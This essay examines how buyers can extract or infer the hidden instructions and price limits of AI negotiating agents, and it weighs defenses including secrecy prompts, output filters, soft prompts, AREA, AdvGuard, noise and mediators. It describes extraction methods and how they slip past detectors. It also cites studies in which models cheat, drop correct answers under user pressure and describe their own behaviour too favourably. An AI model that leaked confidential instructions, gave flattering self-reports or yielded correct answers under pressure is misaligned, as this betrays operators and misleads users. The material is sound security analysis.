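A buyer without a copy of the agent's base model could ask the agent what it would do, or ask a different model for a forecast. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues reported that models trained to predict their own answers to simple hypothetical questions predicted them better than other models trained on the same record of behavior. This suggested that a model has some private knowledge of itself.

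More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often 12 models did things like cheat on a task or give up a correct answer when a user objected. They then tested several ways of predicting which situations would lead to more of this behavior. The models' own predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. Predictions by an outside model that had seen how the target model behaved in other situations reached 0.28. The average behavior of the other models, which can be used without asking the target model anything, reached 0.53.

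The models also described themselves too favorably, reporting less harmful behavior than they predicted for AI agents in general. A buyer who asks the laptop seller how it treats customers would therefore get a flattering answer that mostly describes other AI agents.

The average of other models predicted cheating well (0.89) but did not predict when agents would break a policy they were supposed to follow (−0.09). The models differed most on the policy tests, which are closer to a shop agent's situation. A buyer trying to predict such an agent therefore cannot safely substitute a different model for the agent's own.

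An agent's reasons for a particular decision may be more useful for predicting it than its general account of itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a slightly different question. In all five model families tested, the explanation helped, and it helped more than an unrelated model's explanation of the same answer. If the laptop seller explains why it refused $390, the explanation could help the buyer guess how it will respond to $410. But a negotiating agent may have reasons to mislead, unlike the models in that test.

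None of these studies gave a forecaster a recovered prompt and scored its predictions of a deployed agent's next moves. How much a recovered prompt improves prediction in practice can therefore only be estimated from separate experiments on obedience, wording and randomness.

### Decisions for which the model and the prompt are enough

The argument that knowing the base model and the prompt is nearly enough to predict an agent depends on the buyer being able to run a copy. The copy reproduces the model's habits, imperfect obedience and odd responses to particular words, so the buyer doesn't need to understand them. If memory and tools play little part, the remaining uncertainty is mostly due to chance, which affects single moves much more than averages. For example, if each of 1,000 independent agents cooperates with probability 0.9, nobody can be sure what any one of them will do, but the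 share that cooperates will almost always be between 88% and 92%.

A wholesaler that deals with hundreds of copies of the same selling agent can therefore choose its standard opening offer this way. Knowing the model and the prompt is also enough for decisions that depend on a firm limit. A buyer who knows that the seller won't go below $400 can save time by not offering $300, even if the seller's exact replies are unpredictable.

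Knowing the instructions and testing the agent are not enough to predict its behavior when a single move matters a great deal, when small differences can build up over a long exchange, or when the agent meets a situation the buyer did not test. They also can't reliably rule out rare behavior. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its negotiations, a tester who runs 100 negotiations has a 37% chance of never seeing it happen, but there is a 95% chance that it will happen at least once in 300 real negotiations.

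The agent's remaining unpredictability costs money for a buyer who can make only one offer. Suppose the laptop is worth $480 to the buyer, who knows that the seller's minimum is $400. In tests, a copy of the agent accepts an offer of $400 60% of the time and an offer of $410 90% of the time. The lower offer is worth 0.6 × $80 = $48 on average and the higher one 0.9 × $70 = $63, so the buyer should offer $410. If the buyer could try again after a refusal, starting at $400 would make sense.

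## Defenses that protect the text of the instructions

The laptop shop doesn't want the buyer to learn its $400 minimum. It can tell the agent to keep its instructions secret. It can also check each reply before sending it, replace the instructions with something nobody can read, or screen the buyer's messages for attempts to extract the instructions. Or it can leave the number out of the text it gives the agent.

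### Secrecy instructions and decoys

A secrecy instruction can be a single sentence and requires no access to the model's internals. Zheng and colleagues measured how much it helps in a controlled test on four models whose true prompts they knew. They used JustAsk to try to extract each prompt under three conditions: no defense, a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and a long description of known extraction methods that explained how to recognize and respond to them. The table gives the similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt.

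| Model | No defense | Plain instruction | Description of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced the average similarity by 6.0%, and the description of known attacks reduced it by 18.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with the plain instruction than with no defense, though a difference that small could be chance. The 18.4% is probably a best case, because the description covered the kinds of methods that JustAsk uses. Similarity scores can't show whether a figure such as the $400 leaked.

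An operator can also repeat the instruction after the user's message, where the model may give it more weight. Nayan and colleagues tested this "sandwich" defense on four small open models against two automated attacks. Under one attack, the defense reduced the share of prompts recovered in full from 90% to 37% on GPT-2, a 2019 model, but only from 98% to 95% on the much newer Qwen 2.5.

A decoy is a false instruction that the operator makes easy to extract, hoping that an attacker will accept it and stop looking. Yang and colleagues give the example of a decoy that tells the model it is a superhero. The laptop shop might prefer to plant a false minimum of $430, which a buyer would have trouble checking. But the shop's agent would read the decoy too, and might turn down offers of $410.

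### Checking replies before they go out

The simplest output check compares each reply with the system prompt and removes any matching text. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, such a filter reduced whole-prompt recovery from 74–98% with no defense to 9–33%. It was less effective against paraphrases, and the recovered text still had an average similarity to the real prompt of 0.33–0.63.

A filter that searches for exact text can easily miss a leak. In a small experiment in *Hidden Context Exposure*, Eric (2026) gave an open Gemma model a made-up internal policy containing a code word and three facts, then asked for the policy 20 times. The exact code word appeared in only ten replies, but 19 replies gave away at least two of the facts. In nine of the ten replies without the exact code word, the model had written it with a backslash before each underscore. A person would recognize the word,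 but an exact-match filter would not.

PromptKeeper checks how predictable a reply is instead of searching for particular words. It calculates the average log-likelihood of the reply's n tokens,

(1/n) × Σ log P(token | everything before it),

and compares the result with the range it has recorded for ordinary replies. A model that is copying text in front of it can predict almost every token, so its average should be unusually close to zero. Suppose the laptop seller's normal replies average about −0.9 and rarely rise above −0.5. A reply that recites the prompt might average −0.05, and PromptKeeper would flag it and have the model write another, using a dummy prompt in place of the real one.

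PromptKeeper needs the probabilities of the tokens in the reply and control over what the user receives. It also depends on ordinary replies being fairly alike. Yang and colleagues found that replies vary a great deal in realistic applications, so PromptKeeper often flags harmless ones. Copying can also be harmless, as when an agent quotes its returns policy word for word to a customer. PromptKeeper could also miss a leak such as "we couldn't go below $400", because this is an ordinary sentence for a negotiator and its likelihood may not stand out.

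### Replacing the readable text

Some defenses never give the model readable instructions, so it has none to recite. ProxyPrompt replaces the system prompt with an optimized substitute that is meant to have the same effect but conceals the original wording. Other such defenses use no text instructions at all.

A soft prompt is a series of lists of numbers like the ones a model makes from tokens, except that they don't have to correspond to any real tokens. To make one, PromptObfuscation records how the model behaves under the original prompt on a set of sample questions. It then adjusts the numbers, but not the model's weights, until the model behaves much the same way with the soft prompt in place of the original. SysVec instead adds its learned numbers in the middle layers of the model, so the input contains no substitute prompt. That requires control over how the model runs, which a shop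 renting a closed model does not have.

These defenses also need a new round of training for every prompt. In tests by Yang and colleagues, PromptObfuscation and SysVec took between 12 and 39 minutes per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. That is manageable for a prompt that changes once a month, but a shop with a different minimum price for every laptop would have to store those prices outside the protected prompt.

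### How much usefulness the defenses cost

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, LeakBench, to compare seven defenses on secrecy and usefulness. It has 50 real system prompts, 200 extraction requests for each of three open models, and about 100 ordinary questions for each prompt. GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 10 how much of the prompt each attack revealed and how well the answers to ordinary questions followed the original instructions. The table gives the average ratings for Llama 3.1 8B and includes two later additions, a plain secrecy instruction and the team's own defense, AREA.

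| Defense | How it works | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Forbids disclosure | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Random Insertion | Adds rare or irrelevant words around the prompt | 6.02 | 7.13 |
| Repeated Prefix | Puts long, meaningless text before it | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| Fake Prompt | Adds a decoy | 6.20 | 7.21 |
| Only Local Lookup | Limits how much text the model may quote | 7.09 | 7.59 |
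| PromptKeeper | Checks the likelihood of replies | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt with a soft prompt | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | Replaces the prompt with internal vectors | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | Adds a soft prompt after a secrecy instruction | 1.40 | 7.13 |

The four defenses that add text to the prompt kept the application useful but leaked about as much as the plain instruction. PromptKeeper leaked much less on the other two models, scoring 2.58 on Llama 2 and 2.53 on Mistral, but its usefulness there was only 3.99 and 4.45. Nayan and colleagues found that PromptKeeper cut whole-prompt recovery to 3% or less, but it also spoils harmless replies, which makes that result less impressive.

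The soft prompts and internal vectors almost stopped the leaks but greatly reduced usefulness. Yang and colleagues attributed this loss to the sample questions, which can't cover everything a system prompt does. They trained PromptObfuscation on TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that would seldom trigger a rule about refunds or price floors. In a later trial on three agents, PromptObfuscation preserved the behavior of one that mainly played a character but badly damaged the behavior of one with many detailed rules, which is closer to a negotiating agent.

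They also offer a theorem to explain why replacing a whole prompt takes longer than adding to it. If N possible prompts all lead to different behavior, and each number in a soft prompt can take V distinguishable values, the soft prompt needs at least

log N / log V

numbers. But this minimum is very small. For every possible 200-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000, with V at 1,000, it comes to 301 numbers, and a single position in a soft prompt for Llama 2 7B holds 4,096. There is plenty of room for the instructions, so the difficulty must lie in finding the right numbers.

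### Strengthening the secrecy instruction

AREA keeps the original prompt and tries to make the secrecy instruction work. It adds a soft prompt of eight positions directly after the instruction, to counter the attention drift that Yang and colleagues had found in successful extractions. Training adjusts only these eight positions, and has three aims:

- **Attention.** On ordinary questions, the first token of the reply should give more attention to the secrecy instruction than to the user's message. The penalty is −log [A(instruction) / A(message)], where A is the average attention per token.
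- **Refusal.** On 20 sample extraction requests, the model should reply with a fixed refusal sentence that the instruction contains.
- **Normal behavior.** On ordinary questions, the probabilities for each token should stay close to those the model gives with no defense.

AREA leaks slightly more than the methods that remove the text, but it is about as useful as a plain instruction. Yang and colleagues report an average usability gain of more than 33% over PromptObfuscation and SysVec. Training took about nine minutes per prompt, roughly a third of the average for the other two.

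The team also removed each aim in turn, which helps show whether the attention aim adds anything to the refusal training. Removing either one increased leakage, and removing the refusal training increased it more. Without the attention aim, the model sometimes refused at first and then complied. The attention aim therefore seems to help, though less than the refusal training. Without the third aim, the model produced incoherent text.

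AREA resisted requests designed with the defense in mind well, with leakage ratings of 1.00 to 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 for an undefended model. It did worse in a deliberately extreme test, where the attacker kept whichever requests produced text closest to the real prompt. After 90 rounds, the similarity reached about 0.67, near the level of undefended models in the earlier test. No real attacker could choose requests this way without already having the prompt, but the result shows that AREA can fail. Most of what leaked was paraphrase, which can still reveal details such as a price.

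Training AREA requires the model's weights. Yang and colleagues designed it for platforms that host many applications, so the laptop shop would need its platform to provide it.

### Monitoring a whole conversation

AdvGuard, a defense by Nayan and colleagues, needs neither the model's weights nor the system prompt. It screens messages before they reach the model, and it looks for patterns across a conversation as well as in single messages. It works in five steps:

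1. A small language model trained on extraction attempts gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1. AdvGuard blocks the message if the score is above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard turns each remaining message into an embedding and finds the most similar earlier message in the session. If the similarity is above a threshold, it links the two. The threshold comes from comparing 10,000 harmless messages with one another.
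3. It adds up the similarities within each group of linked messages. Five messages joined by links of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 have a total of 3.2. Someone who keeps rewording the same request will build up a large total.
4. Once a group has 30 messages, a statistical test (Grubbs' test) checks whether its total is unusually high. The test takes the highest total, subtracts the average, and divides by the standard deviation.
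5. A neural network examines the pattern of links in any group that stands out. A chain, in which each message resembles the one before, can have the same total as a star, in which they all resemble a single message. If the network classifies the group as extraction, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues mixed messages from four attack programs into five collections of ordinary requests, with nine ordinary messages for every attack. AdvGuard caught between 91.14% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. Two existing filters that judge each message separately caught only about 35% and 71% of the messages from LeakAgent, an attack program trained by trial and error. When the attacks were mixed with real multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack message and wrongly flagged 1.34% to 3.42% of the rest.

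They then placed AdvGuard between two of the attack programs and their targets, so that each program could react to being blocked. The rate of whole-prompt recovery fell from 74–98% to 1–9%. Screening added an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

False alarms would be a bigger problem for most shops than these tests suggest, because far fewer than one message in ten is likely to be an attack. If one in 1,000 were an attack, AdvGuard would catch at most 100 attacks in 100,000 messages and, at the highest error rate in the tests, flag about 3,400 harmless messages, though the error rate was below 1% in many of the tests. Nayan and colleagues did not test negotiations, which might be harder to judge than ordinary chat because a buyer who offers $380, then $390, then $395 sends a series of very similar messages.

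The minimum of 30 messages matters even more. An entire laptop sale could be over in ten messages, so only the first step would protect it. By itself, that step caught at least 95% of attack messages in one set of tests but only 69% in the conversation tests. Zheng and colleagues got a result from their 41 models in an average of 2.8 turns, and from 33 of them with a single request. An attack that short would end long before AdvGuard had enough messages to look for a pattern.

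The design also does not cover attackers who divide their requests among several accounts, leaks through side channels, or requests hidden in retrieved documents and tool results. Because AdvGuard never examines the agent's replies, it can't detect leaks.

### Why ordinary questions get past these defenses

Prompt inversion can work with ordinary questions, and output2prompt needed only four per application. A filter that blocked such questions would also block many customers, and four messages are far too few for AdvGuard to find a pattern.

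Even open extraction attempts can be hard to recognize. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DataSentinel, a detector for prompt injection, caught only 38.3% of the extraction requests in LeakBench. Many extraction requests look like harmless requests to repeat earlier text and don't try to change what the model is doing. Questions meant for inversion contain even less for a detector to find.

Checking replies doesn't help either, because the replies are normal. Replacing the readable text may not help much, for a reason that follows from its purpose. If c is the original configuration and c′ the protected one, a perfect replacement would satisfy

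P(y | m, c′, u) = P(y | m, c, u)

for every ordinary question u and reply y. The replies would then be exactly as informative as before, and an inverter would do just as well. One of LeakBench's measures of usefulness is how closely the protected agent's answers match the unprotected agent's. An agent with a perfect score on it would give an inverter all the evidence it had before.

Yang and colleagues treat this kind of reconstruction as a separate threat and did not design AREA to stop it. They consider leaks more serious, because a leak can expose sensitive instructions while reconstruction mainly allows imitation. That fits the evidence that inverters recover the gist of a prompt much better than its exact figures. An operator who wants to hide a price floor therefore has less to fear from ordinary questions than one whose business depends on clever instructions.

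### Making disclosure harmless

Security guidance has moved toward assuming that hidden text will leak. OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a new edition of its top ten for language-model applications on August 3. According to the security company Invicti, OWASP renamed the 2025 entry "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure" and expanded it to cover any hidden operational text. SecureFlag, which trains software developers, says the additions include retrieved policies and tool descriptions.

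The wider definition makes sense, because a model can repeat any text it receives. Eric placed the made-up policy in four places: the system prompt, a block labeled as developer instructions, a retrieved document and a tool description. The Gemma model revealed most of the policy in all five attempts for each of the first three places, and in four of five for the tool description. This was a small test of one model, but it gives no reason to think that moving a secret from the system prompt to a tool description would protect it.

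According to Eric's summary of the new entry, OWASP advises assuming that others may discover hidden text, keeping passwords and keys out of it, and not relying on it alone to control who may do what. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says that those securing AI systems have to assume the systems will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable controls on what they can access, decide and do.

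A password or key is simple to move out of the prompt. If the developer of the leaking travel planner had put the mapping key in the program that contacts the mapping service, the agent could have requested a route from that program without receiving the key. Yang and colleagues also cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, where an attacker could use information from the prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and steal files containing secrets. Protecting the prompt better would have made the attack harder to plan, but the tool would still have been unsafe.

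The laptop shop can treat its minimum the same way. The agent sends each offer to a pricing program, which returns only "accept" or "refuse" and blocks any sale below $400. The agent can't recite a number it never received, and a buyer who talks it into agreeing to $200 still won't get the laptop at that price. However, an agent that doesn't know its limit can't plan its concessions around it. The pricing program could suggest each counteroffer instead, but that would move more of the negotiation into ordinary software. The buyer can also still learn about the minimum from which offers the agent accepts.

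Code can't replace everything in an agent's instructions. An agent needs some sensitive facts to do its job, for example that the owner is moving abroad and wants to sell this week. It also needs guidance about tone and judgment that can't be reduced to a yes-or-no check. The operator has to rely on imperfect secrecy for this material, or decide that its disclosure would do little harm.

### Whether instructions should be secret

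Operators have two good commercial reasons for secrecy. A competitor can use a leaked prompt to copy an application that took months to refine, and a bargaining limit is useful only while the other side doesn't know it. If the shop had to publish its $400 minimum, few buyers would offer more, and the shop would probably raise the minimum or refuse to haggle. Secrecy also keeps attackers from learning a model's refusal rules.

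The argument for openness is that people who rely on an agent should be able to find out whose interests it serves. WhatsApp's support chatbot had hidden instructions not to recommend a data protection regulator to people who couldn't delete their accounts. Because users couldn't see these instructions, they didn't know they had a reason to trust the chatbot's advice less or ask elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues' conclusion from their results, that current technology can't keep prompts secret, is too strong, at least for operators who can use defenses such as AdvGuard, AREA and SysVec. Their defense test covered only written instructions, and these three defenses all did much better in their own tests. If the conclusion were right, secrecy would mostly keep information from ordinary customers, because a determined competitor could get it anyway.

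The two sides are often talking about different parts of a configuration. In many US states, real estate agents have to tell buyers that they represent the seller, but they keep the seller's lowest price confidential. The laptop shop could similarly publish that its agent works for the shop and gives refunds only as store credit, and leave the $400 in the pricing program. This would not satisfy a company whose product is mostly a well-written prompt, because publishing the rules would give away what it sells. Such a company could still tell users about any instruction that puts the company's interests ahead of theirs.

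## Defenses that limit what an agent's moves reveal

Even if the laptop shop keeps its $400 minimum out of the prompt, its agent reveals something about the minimum each time it answers an offer. The shop can make the answers less informative only by letting the minimum influence them less, which also makes the minimum less useful to the shop.

### What it costs to use a secret

In the 1960s the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much of a secret a player should use. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) illustrates their result with a game between two players whose interests are exactly opposed. Chance picks one of two payoff tables with equal probability, and only the row player learns which. The two then play that table repeatedly, choosing simultaneously each round and then seeing each other's choices. The numbers in the tables are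 what the row player wins.

| Row player's choice | Table A, Left | Table A, Right | Table B, Left | Table B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row player can win only by playing Top in table A and only by playing Bottom in table B. A row player who acts on the secret in the first round wins 1/2 on average in that round, because the column player does not yet know which side to avoid. But the choice of row reveals which table is in play, so from the second round on, the column player picks Right in table A and Left in table B, and the row player wins nothing.

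The row player could instead ignore the secret and toss a coin between Top and Bottom, which wins 1/4 per round on average whatever the column player does. After two rounds, both strategies average a total of 1/2. After ten, ignoring the secret averages 2.5 and using it averages 0.5. A row player who knows that the tenth round is the last can do a little better by ignoring the secret for nine rounds and using it in the tenth, for an average total of 2.75.

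In some games it is best to reveal part of the secret. In another of Renault's examples, the row player wins 0 per round in the long run by revealing either everything or nothing. The row player can win 1 per round by choosing a row at random at the start, with a 3/4 chance of picking the one that suits the true table, and repeating it in every round. The column player becomes 75% sure of the table and learns nothing more from later rounds. At that level of confidence, every column gives the row player at least 1 on average.

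For the general result, let u(p) be what the informed player can win per round by ignoring the secret when the opponent gives table A a probability of p. The best long-run average is the largest possible value of

Σ λs × u(ps),

where the ps are beliefs the opponent might be led to hold, the λs are their probabilities, and the beliefs average out to p. In words, the informed player releases some chosen amount of information early on, then plays as if it knew no more than the opponent. In a game of T rounds it can average more than this, but the extra is at most a constant divided by √T. A single laptop sale with four offers is short enough that using the secret can pay. A shop that deals with the same wholesaler hundreds of times is much closer to the long game.

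The theorem covers only zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In a sale, both sides lose if a possible deal fails, and a seller whose minimum really is $430 would like the buyer to know it. Renault shows that in games without opposed interests, an equilibrium can include an honest signal about the secret, after which both players follow an agreed plan and punish any departure from it. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) prove that when players value future payoffs by some rules other than the long-run average, the informed player can still secure the same amount, but the opponent may be unable to prevent that player from getting more.

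### Adding noise to offers

Rani proposes a compromise in which the agent uses its limit but blurs its offers. Without the blurring, the agent is a buyer that follows the formula

o(t) = o(1) + (θ − o(1)) × (t / T)^α,

where o(1) on the right is the opening figure, θ is the private limit, T is the number of rounds and α controls how early it concedes. With an opening figure of $380, a limit of $460, four rounds and α = 1, it would offer $400, $420, $440 and $460. The last offer is the limit itself. An observer who knew the other settings could work it out from the first offer, since $20 is a quarter of the way from $380 to $460.

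The defense adds a random amount to each offer, drawn from a bell curve with a spread of

σ(t) = σmax × (1 − t / T)^β.

The noise is strongest at the start and shrinks toward the deadline, so it is less likely to spoil a nearly finished deal. The agent then lowers any offer above θ to θ, so it never offers more than it is allowed to pay.

Rani's aim is differential privacy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes this as a technology that measures the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. The usual version limits how much one person's record can change the published results. Rani's version limits how much a small change in θ can change the offers. For two nearby limits, θ and θ′, and any set S of offer sequences,

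P(offers in S | θ) ≤ e^ε × P(offers in S | θ′) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, an observer would see much the same offers under either limit. If δ is zero, seeing the offers can change the observer's odds between the two limits by a factor of at most e^ε. An observer who starts at even odds could then become at most 52.5% sure which limit applies when ε = 0.1, and at most 99.3% sure when ε = 5.

Rani tested the defense on 3,000 simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Three kinds of machine-learning program were trained on undefended negotiations and then estimated the budget from the offers. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true budget, or about $300 if the scale runs from 0 to 1, as it appears to. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10% of the time.

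| Attacker | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Random forest (many separate decision trees) | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |

The share of successful deals fell from 97.0% to 90.4%. Rani says the attackers' accuracy fell by 43–50%, but those are percentage points; in relative terms, it fell by more than half. The attackers were still three to four times as accurate as guessing. Quadrupling the noise lowered their average accuracy to 26.5% and prevented few additional deals.

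The noise also made deals more expensive, although Rani reports this as a small gain. The paper measures bargaining success as the final price divided by the private limit, and this ratio rose from 0.890 to 0.908. The agents are buyers, so a higher ratio is worse. A buyer with a $5,000 limit would pay about $4,540 instead of $4,450, and about $4,770 at the highest noise level.

### How well the noise holds up

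The attackers in the main test had not been trained on noisy negotiations, so some of their errors may have come from unfamiliarity with the noise. Rani ran a separate test with a neural network that adapted to the defense, and it reached 34.1% accuracy, only 1.6 points above the ordinary network. This is weak reassurance, because the random forest reached 40.2% without adapting. An attacker trained from the start on defended negotiations might do considerably better than either.

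Rani's formulas suggest a simple attack that needs no training, in which an observer takes the third offer to be the agent's limit. The tests used three rounds and kept the noise level from falling below 0.05. In the third round, the offer before noise equals the limit. Half the time the noise is positive, and the agent cuts the offer back to exactly the limit. Another 34% of the time, the offer lands less than 0.05 below it. If the noise and the attackers' margin of error use the same scale, as they seem to, the observer would be right about 84% of the time, which matches the trained attackers' accuracy against an undefended agent. The attack works only if the negotiation reaches the third round, and many of the simulated deals probably closed sooner.

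Rani acknowledges that capping offers at the buyer's private limit can reveal it. The paper's privacy proof assumes that the agent caps them at a public ceiling instead, so it does not cover the tested agents. Rani recommends the public ceiling for real use, but the noise could then push an offer above the buyer's actual budget, which would happen up to half the time in the last round.

Even with a public ceiling, the guarantee would be very weak. Rani calculates the privacy loss in each round as ε(t) = Δ / σ(t), where Δ is the most that a change between nearby limits can move an offer, and adds up the losses. With the test settings (Δ = 1 and σmax = 0.25), the loss is more than 4 in each of the first two rounds and 20 in the third. The total is above 28, which would allow an observer's odds between two nearby limits to change by a factor of more than a trillion. Rani concedes that the total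 may be large and relies on the measured accuracy as practical evidence.

The paper also gives two figures for the slowdown, 1.54 in a table and 1.43 in the text, against a target of no more than 1.5. The table lists 1.08 for the undefended agent, and 1.54 / 1.08 is 1.43, so the figure in the text is probably the defended agent's slowdown relative to the undefended agent. Rani defines the target the same way. If this interpretation is right, the defense narrowly meets the target.

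Repeated dealings would weaken the protection further. A counterparty that met the same agent 25 times, with the same limit, could average the offers from each round and reduce the spread of the noise to a fifth of its original size. The attackers in Rani's study only watched, while a real counterparty could also make test offers. The simulated agents followed a formula, so the results don't show how a language model would bargain with this defense.

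### Why encrypting the limit doesn't hide the pattern

An agent can prove that an offer is within its limits without revealing them. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system in which every offer comes with a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof shows the other side that the price lies between the agent's private minimum and maximum, and reveals nothing else. Each proof takes about 80 milliseconds on a fast device.

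The other side still has to see each price to accept it. The proof protects the limits behind each price but not the sequence of prices, which depends on those limits. Roy and Singh acknowledge this and add that quick replies can suggest the terms are acceptable. The 94% reduction in exposed data that they report counts only leaks through the cryptography. They leave random concession schedules and protection for response times to future work.

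Before any bargaining, their system also checks whether the two sides' price ranges overlap. The calculation runs on encrypted limits, takes 120 milliseconds and returns only yes or no. It raised the success rate by eight points because the agents no longer wasted time on impossible deals. But the answer still reveals something about the other side's limit. If a laptop buyer knew that the seller's limit was at most $80 below the $480 listing price, and could repeat the check with a different false limit each time, they would need only seven tries to find the $400 limit to the nearest dollar.

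### Fixed prices and fixed schedules

Offers that don't depend on the limit reveal nothing about it. Suppose one shop has a minimum of $400 and another $430, and both ask $480, $465, $450 and then $435, whatever the buyer does. A buyer can't tell them apart until the first shop asks for less than $430, which the second can't do. To hide its minimum, the first shop has to stop at $435 too, and it loses every buyer willing to pay at least $400 but less than $435.

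The simplest schedule is a single fixed price, to which each side says only yes or no. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) considers a price based on what buyers and sellers are generally like, not on what this buyer and this seller privately think the item is worth. If the two private values are independent, some fixed price achieves at least 72% of the best possible welfare on average, where welfare is the item's value to whoever ends up with it. No fixed price can guarantee more than 73.81%.

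Those figures can understate the loss. If the laptop is worth $400 to the shop and $430 to the buyer, a fixed price of $450 prevents the sale. The shop keeps a laptop worth $400, which is 93% of the best possible welfare, but the entire $30 gain from trading is lost. A fixed price cannot guarantee any set share of the gains from trade.

Dobzinski and Shaulker raise the welfare guarantee to 74.6% by letting the buyer make an offer above a preset minimum price, and the seller can accept or refuse that offer. The offer depends on what the item is worth to the buyer, so the buyer gives up some privacy.

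### Trusted mediators

A mediator lets each side make concessions that the other doesn't see. *Mediation*, by Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics, analyzes a model in which both sides send their offers privately to a mediator, who stays silent until the offers are compatible and then announces the deal. A bargainer who concedes openly accepts a smaller share, and also looks weak and invites further pressure. With the mediator, a concession that doesn't lead to a deal stays secret.

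The rules have to stop bargainers from using the mediator to spy on each other. Jarque and colleagues forbid withdrawing an offer, because a bargainer could otherwise make a generous one briefly to see whether the other side was ready to compromise. An agent with a mistaken or outdated limit therefore couldn't take back its offer. Bargainers also concede slowly, since those with tougher limits wait for better prices. The mediator's silence still reveals that the other side hasn't yet conceded far enough.

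Mediation doesn't guarantee a compromise. There is always an equilibrium in which both sides hold out for one of the two extreme prices, and this equilibrium was the least efficient in the cases Jarque and colleagues calculated. Among the other equilibria, welfare was lower when bargainers used more of the intermediate prices. In *Robust bilateral trade and mediated bargaining*, Copic and Ponsati describe equilibria of a similar process in which every compatible pair eventually agrees, but only after enough delay.

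A mediator who knew both limits could avoid the delay by setting the price halfway between them, at $440 if the seller's limit is $400 and the buyer's is $480. But a buyer who knew the rule could double the price and subtract $480 to recover the seller's limit. The buyer could also claim a limit of $420 and pay only $410. Dobzinski and Shaulker cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showing that, outside some special cases, no voluntary and self-financing arrangement can achieve every worthwhile trade when both sides can misstate what the item is worth to them.

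The mediator may also have its own interests. *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a mediator would arrange a trade to maximize its own revenue. Yamaguchi notes that many real intermediaries share interests with one of the two sides.

Secure hardware could replace the human mediator. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, consider an inventor who can't sell an idea without describing it and may get nothing once the investor has heard it. In their design, the two parties' AI agents bargain inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The hardware releases the idea and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes the whole session if they don't. Two shopping agents could compare price limits the same way, though the agreed price might still reveal the limits.

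The protection depends on how secure the hardware is. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among several hardware providers, and calculate that the secret is safe only while stealing it would be worth less than the expected penalty. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* (2025) reports that Daniel Genkin, a researcher there, has found major weaknesses in this kind of hardware.

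The agents also have to believe their environment is secure, or they will hold back and lose the benefit. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to answer an investor's questions about an invention, and a judge model scored how much each disclosed, from 0 to 1. They simulated the security evidence rather than running the models in protected hardware. The average score was 0.303 when the prompt described an ordinary environment and 0.445 when it merely claimed a secure one. Adding a successful security check raised the average only to 0.468, while a failed check cut it to 0.091.

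Results for the successful check varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, but three models disclosed less after the check, and GPT-4o's score fell by about 71%. In Bottazzi and Park's earlier experiment with the strategy game Diplomacy, language models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances when failed negotiations stayed secret. The researchers had expected secrecy to lead to more alliances.
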